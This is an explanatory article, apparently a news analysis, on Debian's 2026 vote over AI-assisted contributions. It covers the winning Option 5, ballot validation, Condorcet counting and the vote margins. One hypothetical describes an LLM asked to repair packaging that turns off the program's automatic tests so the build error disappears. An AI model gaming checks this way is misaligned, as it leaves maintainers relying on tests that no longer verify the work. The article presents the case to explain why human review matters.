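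It is less certain that people spend the time they save on review. Help Net Security cited an analysis by the security company OX Security of more than 300 code repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools. According to the analysis, the models' code was no worse per line than people's, but there was too much of it, and the first steps people dropped were reading the code, running it and arguing about it. Debian's volunteers may behave differently, since many have no employer pressing for new features. But in *Debian and the sirens* (2026), Hess was also pessimistic about what would happen if developers used LLMs to package the long chains of dependencies that modern programs need. He expected Debian to become dependent on proprietary software, while people stayed in the loop to do "even less appealing scut-work".

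### The same standards for all work

Under Option 5, contributions must meet the same standards of quality, correctness, maintainability and legal compliance whatever tools contributors use. Contributors should understand, review and test AI output, and modify it where appropriate, before adding it to Debian. Uploading AI output "without appropriate human review" is inconsistent with the project's established practices.

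Very little of this is new, since maintainers already tested their packages and took responsibility for them. The main gain is that reviewers can now quote an official text to someone who uploads code they haven't read.

Option 5 lets contributors review LLM output themselves, so it provides neither the stricter vetting nor the compulsory review by other developers that Simon demanded in March. Help Net Security observed that Debian had added "no new gate". The standards also suit code better than messages, since maintainability hardly applies to an email. Option 5 has no separate rule for messages, whereas Option 3 would have forbidden people to draft them with an LLM.

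The request for disclosure is the main exception to equal treatment, because it applies only to people who use AI. It sets no minimum amount of AI use and includes no suggested form of label. The last paragraph states that generative AI is "neither exempt from nor subject to special rules", which is compatible with the request only because the request isn't a rule.

### Copyright

Option 5 acknowledges that many jurisdictions are still debating who, if anyone, owns AI output and whether it reproduces training material. Debian takes no position on whether such output is copyrightable or derived from copyrighted works. Instead, contributors should consider where their material comes from and avoid adding anything "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify".

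If the project doesn't know the legal status of LLM output, it is hard to see how an individual packager could justify it. But the text doesn't prohibit LLM output, so this sentence can't be meant to rule it all out, as a strict reading would. The word "reasonably" points to a lower standard than the "absolute clarity" Geiger wanted. A contributor would look for specific signs of copying, such as a stranger's copyright notice in the output or a long passage that resembles a known program. Careful people will still miss some copying, but as Help Net Security pointed out, the person who signs the upload has to make the judgement anyway.

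Debian's developers had already argued in February about whether the project could stay neutral. Christian Kastner, who later seconded Option 5, thought that Debian had no standing to decide on principle that all LLM output is legally derivative, and that courts or legislators would settle the question. Jonathan Dowland answered that Debian takes a view through its actions, whether or not it waits for the law. He noted that when somebody writes a new software licence, Debian evaluates it and accepts or rejects software that uses it.

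Dowland was right that whenever Debian distributes AI-written code, it acts as though it has permission to do so. But declining to state a general view has a practical advantage. *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) treated generative AI output as derivative works and called for models to honour all the licences of their training material. If Debian had adopted that view, it would have had to explain why it kept shipping a kernel containing AI-written code. If it had declared the output safe, one adverse court ruling could have forced it to retract that statement. Option 5 lets Debian deal with a suspicious package under its existing licensing rules, as Allbery had suggested in 2024, without first deciding the status of everything LLMs produce.

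### Confidential material and online AI services

Contributors should not disclose confidential material to third-party AI services without explicit authorisation. This covers private communications, cryptographic keys, passwords and other credentials, unpublished information about security bugs, and anything else about Debian that isn't public. Developers already had to keep such information secret, but Debian now names AI services as a place where they may not send it.

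The restriction depends on whether the material is public. Most of what a packager works with is, including the source code, the changelog and the bug reports, and a maintainer may paste all of that into a commercial chatbot. A maintainer may give an unpublished security report only to a model that runs on their own computer.

Option 5 doesn't specify who can authorise an exception. It would presumably be the author for a private email, and whoever set the embargo for a security bug. Even an authorised disclosure must be consistent with Debian's security and privacy requirements. This makes Option 5 stricter than Option 2, which left developers to decide which providers to trust, and looser than Option 4, which provided for no exceptions.

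The clause also applies to how people set up their tools, which matters for coding agents because they open files themselves. A developer who gives an agent access to an entire home directory may accidentally expose private mail or a signing key. Help Net Security cited a count by the security company GitGuardian of 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. The figure doesn't measure how often people send secrets to a model, but it shows how easily programmers leak them.

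### Bulk and automated changes

Debian contributors customarily discuss mass bug reports before filing them. Option 5 extends this custom to mass patches, large-scale code changes and other automated actions that affect many packages or people. Contributors should seek "prior discussion and consensus", and a human should oversee the process and remain accountable for it.

The winning text is more demanding in this respect than Nussbaum's Option 2, which asked people only to discuss their intention. But its duty to consult applies only to actions with a broad impact on the project, so it doesn't cover a single patch from an AI agent, which Option 2's condition did cover.

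The agent described earlier, which updates and uploads outdated packages every night, would go against Option 5 however many packages it works on, because the developer who set it up should review its output before it enters Debian. Under the clause on bulk changes, the developer should also consult the project first if the agent works on hundreds of packages. That clause doesn't apply if the agent works on two packages that the developer maintains alone.

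### An undisclosed packaging change

A hypothetical maintainer looks after a small command-line program. The upstream project releases a new version with a different build system, and the Debian package no longer compiles. The maintainer gives an online LLM the public source code and error messages and asks it to repair the packaging.

The model returns a new version of `debian/rules`, the file that controls how the package is built. It is forty lines long, although most packages need only a few lines with Hess's debhelper tools. It also turns off the program's automatic tests, which makes the error disappear.

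Under Option 5, the maintainer should do the following before uploading anything:

- **Understand and correct the file.** The maintainer cuts it to five lines and turns the tests back on. One test fails because it needs an internet connection, so the maintainer disables only that one.
- **Test the result.** The maintainer builds the package, installs it and runs the program.
- **Consider where the text came from.** Five lines of routine packaging commands give little reason for concern. A long patch to the program itself would need a closer look.
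- **Check the other two restrictions.** The maintainer sent the model nothing confidential and changed only one package, so neither applies.

The maintainer then writes in the changelog that the package uses the new build system and skips a test that needs the internet. The entry is accurate but doesn't mention an LLM. Debian would like the maintainer to disclose the LLM use, but they may leave out that they used one, which one, what they asked and how much of the answer they kept. They then sign and upload the package, and the archive software accepts it without anyone else looking at it.

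A colleague who reads the change later can see the five lines, the changelog and whose key signed the upload, and can rebuild the package to find out whether it works. They can't tell whether a model wrote the first draft, or whether the maintainer read it before signing. The missing label doesn't help, because a change written entirely by hand wouldn't have one either. Whitton wrote similarly in February that Debian couldn't detect an LLM used purely to reorganise code.

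Suppose the maintainer had uploaded the model's forty lines without reading them. The package would still have compiled, and the signature would have been just as valid. A colleague might notice that the tests were off and ask why. If the maintainer couldn't explain, they probably hadn't understood their own upload, which falls short of Debian's standards with or without AI. A reviewer can therefore catch careless work without proving where it came from, but only if it contains a visible mistake.

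A newcomer who can't upload packages needs a developer to check the work and upload it. Option 5 places responsibility on "the contributor who submits it", which could mean either person, and the developer signs the upload. The developer may ask whether the newcomer used an LLM. Debian's policy doesn't require the newcomer to answer, but developers can refuse to upload a stranger's package, so the newcomer may have to answer to get their help.

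### What Option 5 leaves out

Haber kept Nussbaum's opening paragraph but dropped the next one, which acknowledged concerns about scrapers, the environment and AI's effects on society. Option 5 discusses the legal uncertainty and the need for careful review but mentions none of these wider concerns. Hertzog objected to the omission.

Mahinovs didn't mind it, because he thought guidance on the environment belonged in a separate policy. But Haber did include a benefit of AI. Someone who had spent months defending Debian's websites against scrapers could fairly object that the project had officially recognised how AI tools help their users without mentioning what the tools' makers had done to Debian.

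Option 5 also doesn't expressly give maintainers the right to refuse AI-assisted work, though they probably have that right under the constitution anyway. The sentence saying that AI is not subject to special rules concerns the standards Debian sets for everyone, not one maintainer's decision about a patch, although an annoyed contributor could quote it. Hess opposed LLM use in Debian, but he also expected individuals to keep choosing "what they do and accept". Hertzog still wanted a further statement to confirm the right.

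A refusal is also hard to carry out when contributors don't have to label their patches. If a maintainer wants no LLM-written changes and a colleague uploads one to their package, Option 5 gives the maintainer nothing specific to cite, unlike Options 3 and 6. The two developers would have to settle it themselves or take it to the Technical Committee.

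## How the ballots were counted

Debian received 575 emailed ballots before voting closed on 28 August. It counted 425 of them, one for each developer who cast a valid vote. Debian had 1,045 developers, so turnout was about 41%.

Debian received nearly 600 emails in the vote. Some press reports gave this as the number of voters, but anyone can send more than one email. Every email that Debian rejected had failed a specific check, contrary to some reports that it had rejected many ballots without a reason.

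### From 575 emails to 425 voters

Debian's voting software, Devotee, processes each email in stages. According to Debian's statistics for the vote, it could not decode six of the 575 emails, and another 70 failed the signature check. The remaining 499 all came from people listed in Debian's directory of developers, but 61 contained a ballot that the software could not read, which left 438 valid ballots.

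The signature check establishes who sent the ballot. Each developer has a private cryptographic key for signing messages, and Debian keeps the matching public keys in a keyring. Debian told voters in its instructions for a 2019 vote that the software accepted only messages whose signatures matched a key in the keyring. A ballot can therefore fail because the sender isn't a developer, because a developer used the wrong key, or because an email program changed the text after the developer signed it. The statistics do not break down failures by cause.

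Most unreadable ballots contain a non-printing character that the software can't process, usually one that looks like a space on the screen. A voter could introduce one by copying text from a web page, without being able to see it.

Debian sent 137 rejection notices, which matches the total of 6, 70 and 61 failed emails. A developer who received a notice before the deadline could correct the problem and vote again, so fewer than 137 people may have lost their vote. The totals don't show how many later voted successfully.

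The 438 valid ballots came from 425 developers, so 13 were repeat ballots. The constitution lets the secretary decide for each vote whether developers may change their ballots. Only one ballot per person counted.

### How voters can check their own ballots

Debian publishes a list of the people who voted, and each published ballot carries a code in place of a name. According to the call for votes, as quoted on Hacker News, developers would receive a secret in an encrypted email. They can use it to calculate their code and find their ballot. The code is a cryptographic hash, which is easy to calculate from the secret but impractical to reverse.

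While voting was open, Debian showed only a dummy list with random codes. If it had shown the real codes as ballots arrived, someone could have compared them with the growing list of voters and worked out which code belonged to which voter.

Three voters did not get an acknowledgement. This usually happens when a developer signs a ballot with an expired key. Debian still counts the ballot, but the encryption software will not encrypt a reply to that key. If the secret came with the acknowledgement, as seems likely, these three voters could not check their ballots.

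Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that in this kind of system, a voter who can find their own ballot can also show it to somebody else, which makes it possible to sell a vote or pressure a colleague. Another commenter noted that whoever hands out the secrets could know which one each voter received. The constitution guarantees only that a voter's identity will not become public, so developers still have to trust the secretary with it.

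### The counting rules

Debian uses a form of the Condorcet method, which compares the options in pairs. In each pair, the option that more voters ranked higher wins. An option that beats every other option wins the vote.

Most of the rules are there for more awkward results. Under Debian's constitution, the count goes through these steps:

1. Drop any option that too few voters rank above "None of the above". The minimum, called the quorum, is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers.
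2. Drop any option that does not beat "None of the above" by the majority it needs.
3. Compare the remaining options in pairs, including "None of the above". One option defeats another if more voters rank it higher.
4. Find the Schwartz set. To do this, remove every option that some other option defeats, directly or through a chain of defeats, unless it defeats that option in return, again directly or through a chain.
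5. If options in the Schwartz set still defeat one another, cancel the weakest of those defeats and go back to step 4.
6. When no such defeats are left, the option in the set wins. If there are several, the project leader chooses among them with a casting vote.

"None of the above" does not have to pass the first two steps, so it is always in the count and can win. If it won, Debian would adopt none of the proposals.

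Debian applies the quorum to each option separately, which *The Debian Voting System* lists among Debian's changes to the plain Condorcet method. Only voters who rank an option above "None of the above" count towards its quorum, so opponents never harm their own side by voting. Under a minimum turnout rule, they might defeat a proposal more easily by staying away, because votes against it would count towards the turnout.

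### What happens if there is a cycle

A group's preferences can go round in a circle even when every member's are perfectly consistent. Suppose nine developers are choosing a city for a meeting, and all nine would accept any of the three candidates:

- Four rank Lisbon first, Oslo second and Prague third.
- Three rank Oslo first, Prague second and Lisbon third.
- Two rank Prague first, Lisbon second and Oslo third.

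Lisbon defeats Oslo by 6 to 3, Oslo defeats Prague by 7 to 2, and Prague defeats Lisbon by 5 to 4. Each city defeats the others either directly or through a chain, so all three are in the Schwartz set and step 4 removes none of them.

Step 5 cancels the weakest defeat, Prague's 5 to 4 win over Lisbon. Now nothing defeats Lisbon, and it defeats Oslo directly and Prague through Oslo. Lisbon is the only city left in the set and wins, although five of the nine developers prefer Prague to it. Any other choice would have overridden a larger group. Choosing Oslo would have overridden the six who prefer Lisbon to it, and choosing Prague would have overridden the seven who prefer Oslo to it.

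Debian measures the strength of a defeat by the number of voters who preferred the winning option, not by the margin. The two measures can rank defeats differently when many voters rank options equally. In the LLM vote, Option 2 defeated Option 4 by 181 to 136, and Option 6 defeated Option 4 by 189 to 164. Option 2 won by the larger margin, but its win counts as the weaker defeat because it had fewer votes. If two defeats have the same number of votes on the winning side, the one with more votes on the losing side is weaker.

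In August 2026, there was no cycle among the nine choices, and the project leader did not need to cast a deciding vote.

### Quorum and majority

Devotee began the count less than three minutes after voting closed. With 1,045 developers, the quorum was 3 × √1045 ÷ 2, or about 48.5, so an option needed at least 49 voters to rank it above "None of the above". All eight options met the quorum, and Option 1 had the fewest such voters, with 144.

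The quorum is less than 5% of the developers, which is low for a project of this size. It would rise slowly as the project grew, reaching only about 69 if the number of developers doubled. It mainly stops a handful of people from deciding for everyone when very few vote.

The majority test eliminated two options. The figures in the table come from Debian's vote page. Each option's ratio is the number of voters who ranked it above "None of the above" divided by the number who ranked it below. The remaining voters ranked the option and "None of the above" equally.

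| Option | Above | Below | Equal | Ratio | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Geiger) | 144 | 257 | 24 | 0.560 | 3 | Dropped |
| 2 (Nussbaum) | 267 | 139 | 19 | 1.921 | More than 1 | Passed |
| 3 (Jackson) | 176 | 230 | 19 | 0.765 | More than 1 | Dropped |
| 4 (Bécue) | 259 | 146 | 20 | 1.774 | More than 1 | Passed |
| 5 (Haber) | 281 | 126 | 18 | 2.230 | More than 1 | Passed |
| 6 (Frost) | 276 | 133 | 16 | 2.075 | More than 1 | Passed |
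| 7 (Spreemann) | 213 | 192 | 20 | 1.109 | More than 1 | Passed |
| 8 (Levsen) | 225 | 176 | 24 | 1.278 | More than 1 | Passed |

Option 1 needed a 3:1 majority to change the Social Contract. With 257 voters against it, that meant 771 in favour, far more than the number of people who voted. It would have failed with a simple majority too, because more voters ranked it below "None of the above" than above.

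No other option on the ballot would have met the threshold either. Option 5 had the highest ratio, with 281 voters ranking it above the default option and 126 below, or about 69% of those who preferred one to the other. It won because it was a position statement, which did not have to meet the threshold. As an amendment to the Social Contract, it would have needed 378 votes against the same opposition.

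Devotee dropped Jackson's Option 3, which needed only a simple majority over "None of the above" and missed it by 54 votes. Option 7 met the same requirement by 21 votes. Devotee would have dropped it too if 11 of the 213 voters who ranked it above "None of the above" had ranked it below.

Voters can use the majority test against a rival to their preferred option by ranking the rival below "None of the above", even if they find it acceptable, and hoping that enough others do the same. Eliminating Option 5 this way would have required 78 of the 281 voters who ranked it above "None of the above" to rank it below instead. The tactic is also risky, because voters who misstate what they find acceptable may help defeat every proposal they could have accepted.

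### The two-way contests

The next table shows the result of every two-way contest, from the raw count by Debian (2026). Each number is how many voters ranked the row's option above the column's option. Debian lists the options in ballot order, but this table lists them in the order they finished. "None" stands for "None of the above".

| Ranked above → | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 | None | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
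| **Option 5** | – | 203 | 210 | 232 | 244 | 251 | 281 | 272 | 287 |
| **Option 2** | 148 | – | 178 | 181 | 229 | 238 | 267 | 257 | 273 |
| **Option 6** | 130 | 173 | – | 189 | 225 | 236 | 276 | 260 | 277 |
| **Option 4** | 115 | 136 | 164 | – | 228 | 238 | 259 | 259 | 274 |
| **Option 8** | 154 | 162 | 155 | 164 | – | 179 | 225 | 203 | 232 |
| **Option 7** | 139 | 149 | 133 | 150 | 148 | – | 213 | 193 | 230 |
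| **None** | 126 | 139 | 133 | 146 | 176 | 192 | – | 230 | 257 |
| **Option 3** | 127 | 125 | 118 | 133 | 124 | 132 | 176 | – | 213 |
| **Option 1** | 115 | 111 | 108 | 118 | 92 | 95 | 144 | 88 | – |

The number in the row for Option 5 and the column for Option 2 shows that 203 voters ranked Option 5 above Option 2. The number in the row for Option 2 and the column for Option 5 shows that 148 voters ranked Option 2 above Option 5. Option 5 therefore won the contest between them by 55 votes.

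A voter who gave all nine choices different ranks added one vote to 36 of the table's 72 cells. Hertzog, for example, published a ranking with Option 2 near the top and Option 5 lower down but still above "None of the above". If he voted that way, he was one of the 148 voters who preferred Option 2 to Option 5 and also one of the 281 who ranked Option 5 above "None of the above". His ballot would then have helped Option 5, the eventual winner, pass the majority test even though he preferred Option 2.

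Option 5 won all eight of its contests:

- 203 to 148 against Option 2
- 210 to 130 against Option 6
- 232 to 115 against Option 4
- 244 to 154 against Option 8
- 251 to 139 against Option 7
- 281 to 126 against "None of the above"
- 272 to 127 against Option 3
- 287 to 115 against Option 1

The official count did not include the last two, because Devotee had already dropped Options 3 and 1. Option 5 defeated each of the other six remaining choices. The Schwartz set therefore contained only Option 5, and the count ended.

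The table doesn't show how many voters ranked Option 5 first. An option can win every two-way contest without the most first-place votes if enough voters who prefer something else rank it second or third. Anyone who wants the number of first-place votes has to count them from the published ballots.

### The full order

Debian's rules determine a winner but do not officially rank the other options. The table still gives a complete order, because each option defeated every option below it. Every number above the diagonal of dashes is larger than its counterpart below the diagonal.

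| Place | Option | Contests won | Result against the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Option 5 | 8 | 203 to 148 |
| 2 | Option 2 | 7 | 178 to 173 |
| 3 | Option 6 | 6 | 189 to 164 |
| 4 | Option 4 | 5 | 228 to 164 |
| 5 | Option 8 | 4 | 179 to 148 |
| 6 | Option 7 | 3 | 213 to 192 |
| 7 | None of the above | 2 | 230 to 176 |
| 8 | Option 3 | 1 | 213 to 88 |
| 9 | Option 1 | 0 | – |

Options 1 and 3, which failed the majority test, are at the bottom of the order. Debian's graph of the results shows Option 3 ahead of Option 1 by 125 votes, but with a dotted line because that contest no longer counted. Putting both options back into the count would not have changed the winner, because Option 1 lost to every other option and Option 3 defeated only Option 1.

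Option 2 finished ahead of Option 6 by five votes. If three voters who preferred Option 2 had reversed the two, Option 6 would have come second. Slightly more voters also ranked Option 6 above "None of the above" (276, compared with 267 for Option 2). Ordering the proposals by their ratios in the majority test would therefore put Option 6 second and Option 2 third, and leave the others where they were.

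If Option 5 had not been on the ballot and everyone had ranked the other options the same way, Option 2 would have won by that margin of five. Removing any of the other options would not have changed the winner, because Option 5 would still have defeated every remaining option.

The similar options on the ballot did not reduce one another's chances of winning. *The Debian Voting System* explains that Debian's version of the Condorcet method is "clone-proof", meaning that a group neither gains nor loses by putting up extra candidates that are essentially copies of one another.

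### Why the pairs do not add up to 425

Of the 425 voters, 203 preferred Option 5 to Option 2, and 148 preferred Option 2 to Option 5. The other 74 ranked the two equally, so their ballots counted for neither option in this comparison.

Voters who expressed no preference between two options either gave both the same number or left both blank, and the totals don't distinguish between these cases. Numbering one option and leaving the other blank counts as a preference for the numbered one.

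The ballot generator in *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* gave each choice a different rank, so voters who used it had to edit the text by hand to create a tie. Across all 36 pairs of options, voters still ranked the two equally about 12% of the time.

The number of ties varied widely between pairs of options. Options 1 and 3 had the most, with 124 voters (29%) ranking them equally, followed by Options 2 and 4 with 108. Some of those 108 may have agreed with Verhelst and Mahinovs that Options 2 and 4 were much the same, while others probably disliked both and left them blank.

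For each proposal, only 16 to 24 voters ranked it equal to "None of the above", so at least 94% of voters judged it either acceptable or unacceptable.

In its 2019 instructions, Debian warned that the software ranks the default option, if left blank, equal to any other blank choices. Suppose a voter wrote a 1 next to Option 7 and left the rest of the ballot empty, including "None of the above", the default option in this vote. That ballot would count for Option 7 in all eight of its contests, but it would not count against Option 5 in the majority test, because Option 5 and "None of the above" would be tied. To reject Option 5, the voter would have had to give "None of the above" a number too.

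### How many votes it would have taken to change the winner

Option 2 came closest to defeating Option 5. If 28 of the 203 voters who ranked Option 5 above Option 2 had reversed that order, Option 2 would have beaten Option 5 by 176 to 175. It would then have defeated every other choice and won the vote.

Option 6 was further behind, and because of the rule on cycles, narrowly defeating Option 5 would not have been enough for it to win. If 41 voters had swapped Options 5 and 6 and changed nothing else, Option 6 would have defeated Option 5 by 171 to 169. But Option 5 would still have defeated Option 2, and Option 2 would still have defeated Option 6, so the three would have formed a cycle like the one with the cities. Devotee would have cancelled the weakest defeat, which would have been Option 6's defeat of Option 5 with 171 votes, and Option 5 would still have won.

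Option 6 would have needed 48 such voters to win. It would then have defeated Option 5 by 178 to 162, with as many winning votes as Option 2's 178 to 173 defeat of Option 6. When two defeats have the same number of winning votes, the one with more votes on the losing side is weaker. Devotee would therefore have cancelled Option 2's defeat of Option 6, leaving Option 6 undefeated.

The rejected emails are very unlikely to have changed the winner. Even if the 61 unreadable ballots came from 61 different developers, none of whom managed to vote later, at least 56 of those developers would have had to prefer Option 2 to Option 5 for Option 2 to overtake it. Only 42% of the voters whose ballots counted and who ranked one above the other had that preference. If all 137 failed emails had come from different developers who never cast a valid ballot, those developers would have had to favour Option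 2 by about 97 to 40.

Only five votes separated Options 2 and 6, so the votes of a few developers who gave up after a rejection notice could have changed which option came second.

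## Why voluntary disclosure beat a ban

The published totals explain the bans' defeat much better than Option 5's win. Most voters who took a side preferred allowing AI-assisted work to banning it, and Option 7 lost both to texts that asked for disclosure and to texts that left it voluntary. It is harder to tell why voters preferred Option 5 to the other proposals that allowed AI, because each differed from it in several ways.

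### Whether the 3:1 requirement defeated the ban

The ban in Option 1 would have failed even without its 3:1 majority requirement. In Debian's count, it fell short of a simple majority and lost to Option 5 by 287 to 115.

The requirement might also have hurt the ban indirectly. Some voters who wanted to keep AI output out of Debian may have disliked putting the rule in the Social Contract, where it would be hard to repeal. In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, Verhelst expected Option 3 to have a better chance of reaching its majority than Option 1 because Option 3 didn't change the Social Contract. More voters accepted Option 3 (176) than Option 1 (144), but both failed.

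Option 7 is a better test because it was a ban that needed only a simple majority. It got that majority, by 213 to 192, but lost to Option 5 by 251 to 139. The result would have been reversed if 57 of the voters who preferred Option 5 had ranked Option 7 above it.

At least 69 voters ranked Option 7, but not Option 1, above "None of the above". They may have objected to amending the Social Contract, or to Geiger's broader ban on any AI assistance. The two objections can't be separated because nobody proposed an equally broad ban as an ordinary resolution. Such a resolution would have been stricter than Option 7, though, and seems unlikely to have won the extra votes needed to beat Option 5.

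Of the 425 people who voted, 213 found Option 7, the ban, acceptable. That was just over half, so the ban would have beaten Option 5 if all of them had preferred it. But only 139 voters ranked the ban above Option 5, so at least 74 people found the ban acceptable but did not prefer it. Only 35 voters ranked the two options equally, so at least 39 people accepted the ban but preferred Option 5.

### Whether the strict proposals split their support

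Options 1, 3, 7 and 8 would all have banned or strongly discouraged AI use. If Debian had asked each voter to name one favourite, having four such proposals could have ruined their chances. Suppose 100 developers vote on two bans, a neutral text and a text that allows AI with conditions:

- 24 rank Ban A first, Ban B second, the neutral text third and the conditions last.
- 21 rank Ban B first, Ban A second, the neutral text third and the conditions last.
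- 30 rank the neutral text first, the conditions second and the bans below them.
- 25 rank the conditions first, the neutral text second and the bans below them.

If only first choices count, the neutral text wins with 30, but the supporters of the two bans would have won with 45 if they had agreed on a single text.

Comparing the options in pairs removes this problem. The neutral text beats Ban A and Ban B by 55 to 45 each, because all 45 supporters of a ban count in both contests. It also beats the conditions by 75 to 25. If one ban were withdrawn, the other would still lose by 55 to 45.

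The same reasoning applies to the LLM vote. In pairwise comparisons with Option 5, Option 8 received 154 votes, Option 7 received 139, Option 3 received 127 and Option 1 received 115. Withdrawing any three of these options would not have given the fourth any more votes against Option 5 unless voters had also changed their minds about it. Some developers had long been relaxed about crowded ballots for this reason. In a message quoted on the voting list in May 2025, a developer who had sponsored a rival's proposal saw no need to minimise the number of options, and wanted to work with the rival to clarify the differences between their texts without merging them.

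A voter who ranked only Option 7 did nothing to help Option 8 against Option 5, because options left blank count as tied. But there were too few ties to change the result. Only 27 voters ranked Options 5 and 8 equally, and if all of them had preferred Option 8, Option 5 would still have won by 244 to 181. If all 35 voters who tied Options 5 and 7 had preferred Option 7, Option 5 would still have won by 251 to 174.

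Some voters may have ranked Option 8 above Option 5 because of the climate, and others may have ranked Option 7 above Option 5 because of the burden on reviewers. A single proposal addressing both concerns might have done better than any of the four, but the totals do not show how much the two groups overlapped. Option 8, which came closest of the four, would have needed 46 voters to change sides.

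### What is known about first choices

Debian's results page does not list first-choice totals, but the two-way contests show the most each option could have. A ballot that ranks an option alone in first place counts for it in every contest, so the number of these ballots can't exceed the fewest votes the option received in any contest.

Option 5's lowest total in any head-to-head comparison was 203 votes, against Option 2, so at most 203 voters (48%) ranked it alone in first place. The next-highest limits are 154 for Option 8, 148 for Option 2 and 133 for Option 7. The nine limits total 1,215, nearly three times the number of voters, so many of the true figures must be far lower. On these figures alone, Option 8 or Option 2 could have had more first places than the winner.

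It would not be unusual for the winning option to have few first-place votes. In Debian's 2021 vote on Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation, the winning option was to make no public statement. It had 147 first-place votes, or 35%, according to Electorama, a website that recounts ranked votes by different methods. The next option had 98, so a count of first choices would have produced the same winner.

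### Whether voters rejected disclosure

Help Net Security reported in its headline that developers had rejected a ban and "left disclosure voluntary". That describes the policy accurately, but it doesn't explain the result, because developers did not vote on disclosure separately.

There is some evidence for that reading. Option 5 beat the two permissive options that asked people to disclose AI use, Option 2 by 55 votes and Option 4 by 117. Voters who use AI and don't want to label their work had a reason to prefer Option 5.

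But Options 5, 6 and 8 all left disclosure voluntary, so dislike of disclosure can't explain why Option 5 beat Option 6 by 80 votes, more than its margin over Option 2. The table compares these three options with the two that asked for disclosure.

| Disclosure voluntary | Disclosure requested | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 5 | Option 2 | 203 to 148 | Voluntary |
| Option 5 | Option 4 | 232 to 115 | Voluntary |
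| Option 6 | Option 2 | 173 to 178 | Requested |
| Option 6 | Option 4 | 189 to 164 | Voluntary |
| Option 8 | Option 2 | 162 to 229 | Requested |
| Option 8 | Option 4 | 164 to 228 | Requested |

The voluntary texts won three contests and lost three. If voters had cared mainly about avoiding disclosure, Option 6 should have beaten Option 2, and Option 8 should not have lost to both of the texts that contained a request for disclosure.

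Most voters also found a request for disclosure acceptable, with 267 ranking Option 2 above "None of the above" and 259 ranking Option 4 above it. At least 123 people accepted both Option 2 and Option 5. Option 3, which made disclosure compulsory, did much worse, but it also threatened disciplinary action and banned writing messages with an LLM.

To measure the effect of disclosure, Debian would have needed two options that differed only in their disclosure sentence. Nobody proposed such a pair, although a developer could have copied Option 5, changed "encourage" to "require", and looked for five developers to second it. Under Debian's counting rules, the extra option would have done Option 5 little harm.

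Options 2 and 5 differ in many other ways. In Debian's published texts, Option 2 sets conditions and lists concerns about the environment and scrapers, while Option 5 is neutral and includes a sentence about productivity. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 55-vote margin. Some may have worked against Option 5, in which case the others had a combined effect of more than 55 votes.

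Options 6 and 8 share much of their wording, so comparing them is closer to a controlled comparison. Option 6 beat Option 8 by 225 votes to 155. The most obvious difference is Option 8's climate argument, which probably lost it votes, but Option 8 also left out two of Option 6's provisions.

The results fit a general preference for fewer restrictions better than a specific dislike of disclosure. The options finished roughly in order from permissive to strict, although Option 6, which discouraged AI, beat Option 4, which accepted it, and Option 7, the ban, beat Option 3, which would have let people submit AI-written code if they disclosed it. The preference was still strong enough that the ban would have failed even if Option 5 had not been on the ballot, since it lost to Option 2 by 238 to 149 and to Option 4 by 238 to 150.

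### Whether Option 5 was merely the least disliked

*Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026), a scathing blog post about Debian, praises ranked voting for selecting the option that is "least hated across all voters". Fewer voters ranked Option 5 below "None of the above" than any other option, but the margin over Option 6 was only seven (126 to 133).

Option 5 beat Option 6 by 210 votes to 130, a wide enough margin to suggest that voters didn't merely tolerate it. At least 132 voters found both options acceptable. The most likely reason some of them preferred Option 5 is that Option 6 officially encouraged contributors to avoid AI, which many AI users would not have wanted. Others may have liked Option 5's sentence about productivity, or disliked Option 6's support for maintainers who turn down AI-assisted work.

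Verhelst read Option 5 as an attempt at a middle ground between people who think LLMs are good and people who think they are bad. A sceptic could have preferred it to Options 2 and 4 because it does not state that Debian allows or accepts AI-assisted work. The totals slightly support this. Levsen's condemnation of LLM use (Option 8) was ranked above Option 5 by 154 voters, while Bécue's acceptance of LLM use (Option 4) was ranked above it by only 115. At least 39 people therefore preferred Option 8 to the winning text but did not prefer Option 4 to it.

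Those 39 voters did not necessarily prefer Option 5 to Option 4. In total, 78 voters ranked the two equally, including any opponents of AI who left both blank. The winning text may have attracted people from both sides, but the totals are also consistent with it winning mostly because of people who wanted as few restrictions as possible.

### What the 64% figure means

After the result, Lucas Nussbaum described the community as split 64% to 36% between the winning option and the most popular ban. *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* quotes this figure and a second one, 61% to 39%, for the most popular option that discouraged AI.

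The first figure comes from the contest between Options 5 and 7. Of the 390 voters who ranked one above the other, 251 (64%) preferred Option 5. Nussbaum's calculation leaves out the 35 who ranked the two equally.

Many of the 251 voters who ranked Option 5 above Option 7 may have preferred another option to both, so the 64% figure does not mean that 64% of voters made Option 5 their first choice. If Hertzog voted as he wrote, he was one of them, because he placed four other proposals above Option 5 and Option 5 above Option 7. The next table shows how the percentage changes with the question.

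| What voters did | Number | Share of all 425 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked Option 5 above "None of the above" | 281 | 66% |
| Ranked Option 5 above Option 7 | 251 | 59% |
| Ranked Option 5 above Option 8 | 244 | 57% |
| Ranked Option 5 above Option 2 | 203 | 48% |
| Put Option 5 alone in first place | At most 203 | At most 48% |

Nussbaum's second figure matches the contest between Options 5 and 8, which Option 5 won by 244 to 154 (61% to 39%). Option 6 also encouraged people to avoid AI, and it finished higher than Option 8. Using Option 6 instead would give almost the same result, 62% to 38%.

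Both figures compare the winner with one alternative at a time, so they don't measure how many people in Debian support or oppose AI. Hertzog, for example, wished he could make LLMs disappear, but he would count among the 64% in Nussbaum's first comparison.

### Reasons three voters gave

Hertzog, Mahinovs and Verhelst each published their reasoning. Their accounts are more useful as examples of how a person could arrive at a ranking than as evidence of what the other 422 voters thought. None of the three favoured a ban, so their reasoning cannot explain why 139 people preferred Option 7 to the winner.

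Hertzog wanted to make a political statement about the AI industry, but he also wanted a result that would not divide Debian too much, or drive newcomers away by committing the project to a position it might later struggle to defend. He decided that a clear answer on whether to accept LLM contributions mattered more than the statement. As a computer scientist, he also found the potential of LLMs "done right" hard to ignore.

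He therefore ranked Options 2 and 4 first. Both asked for disclosure, but he did not mention it in his reasons. Someone who saw only his ballot might think he supported labelling.

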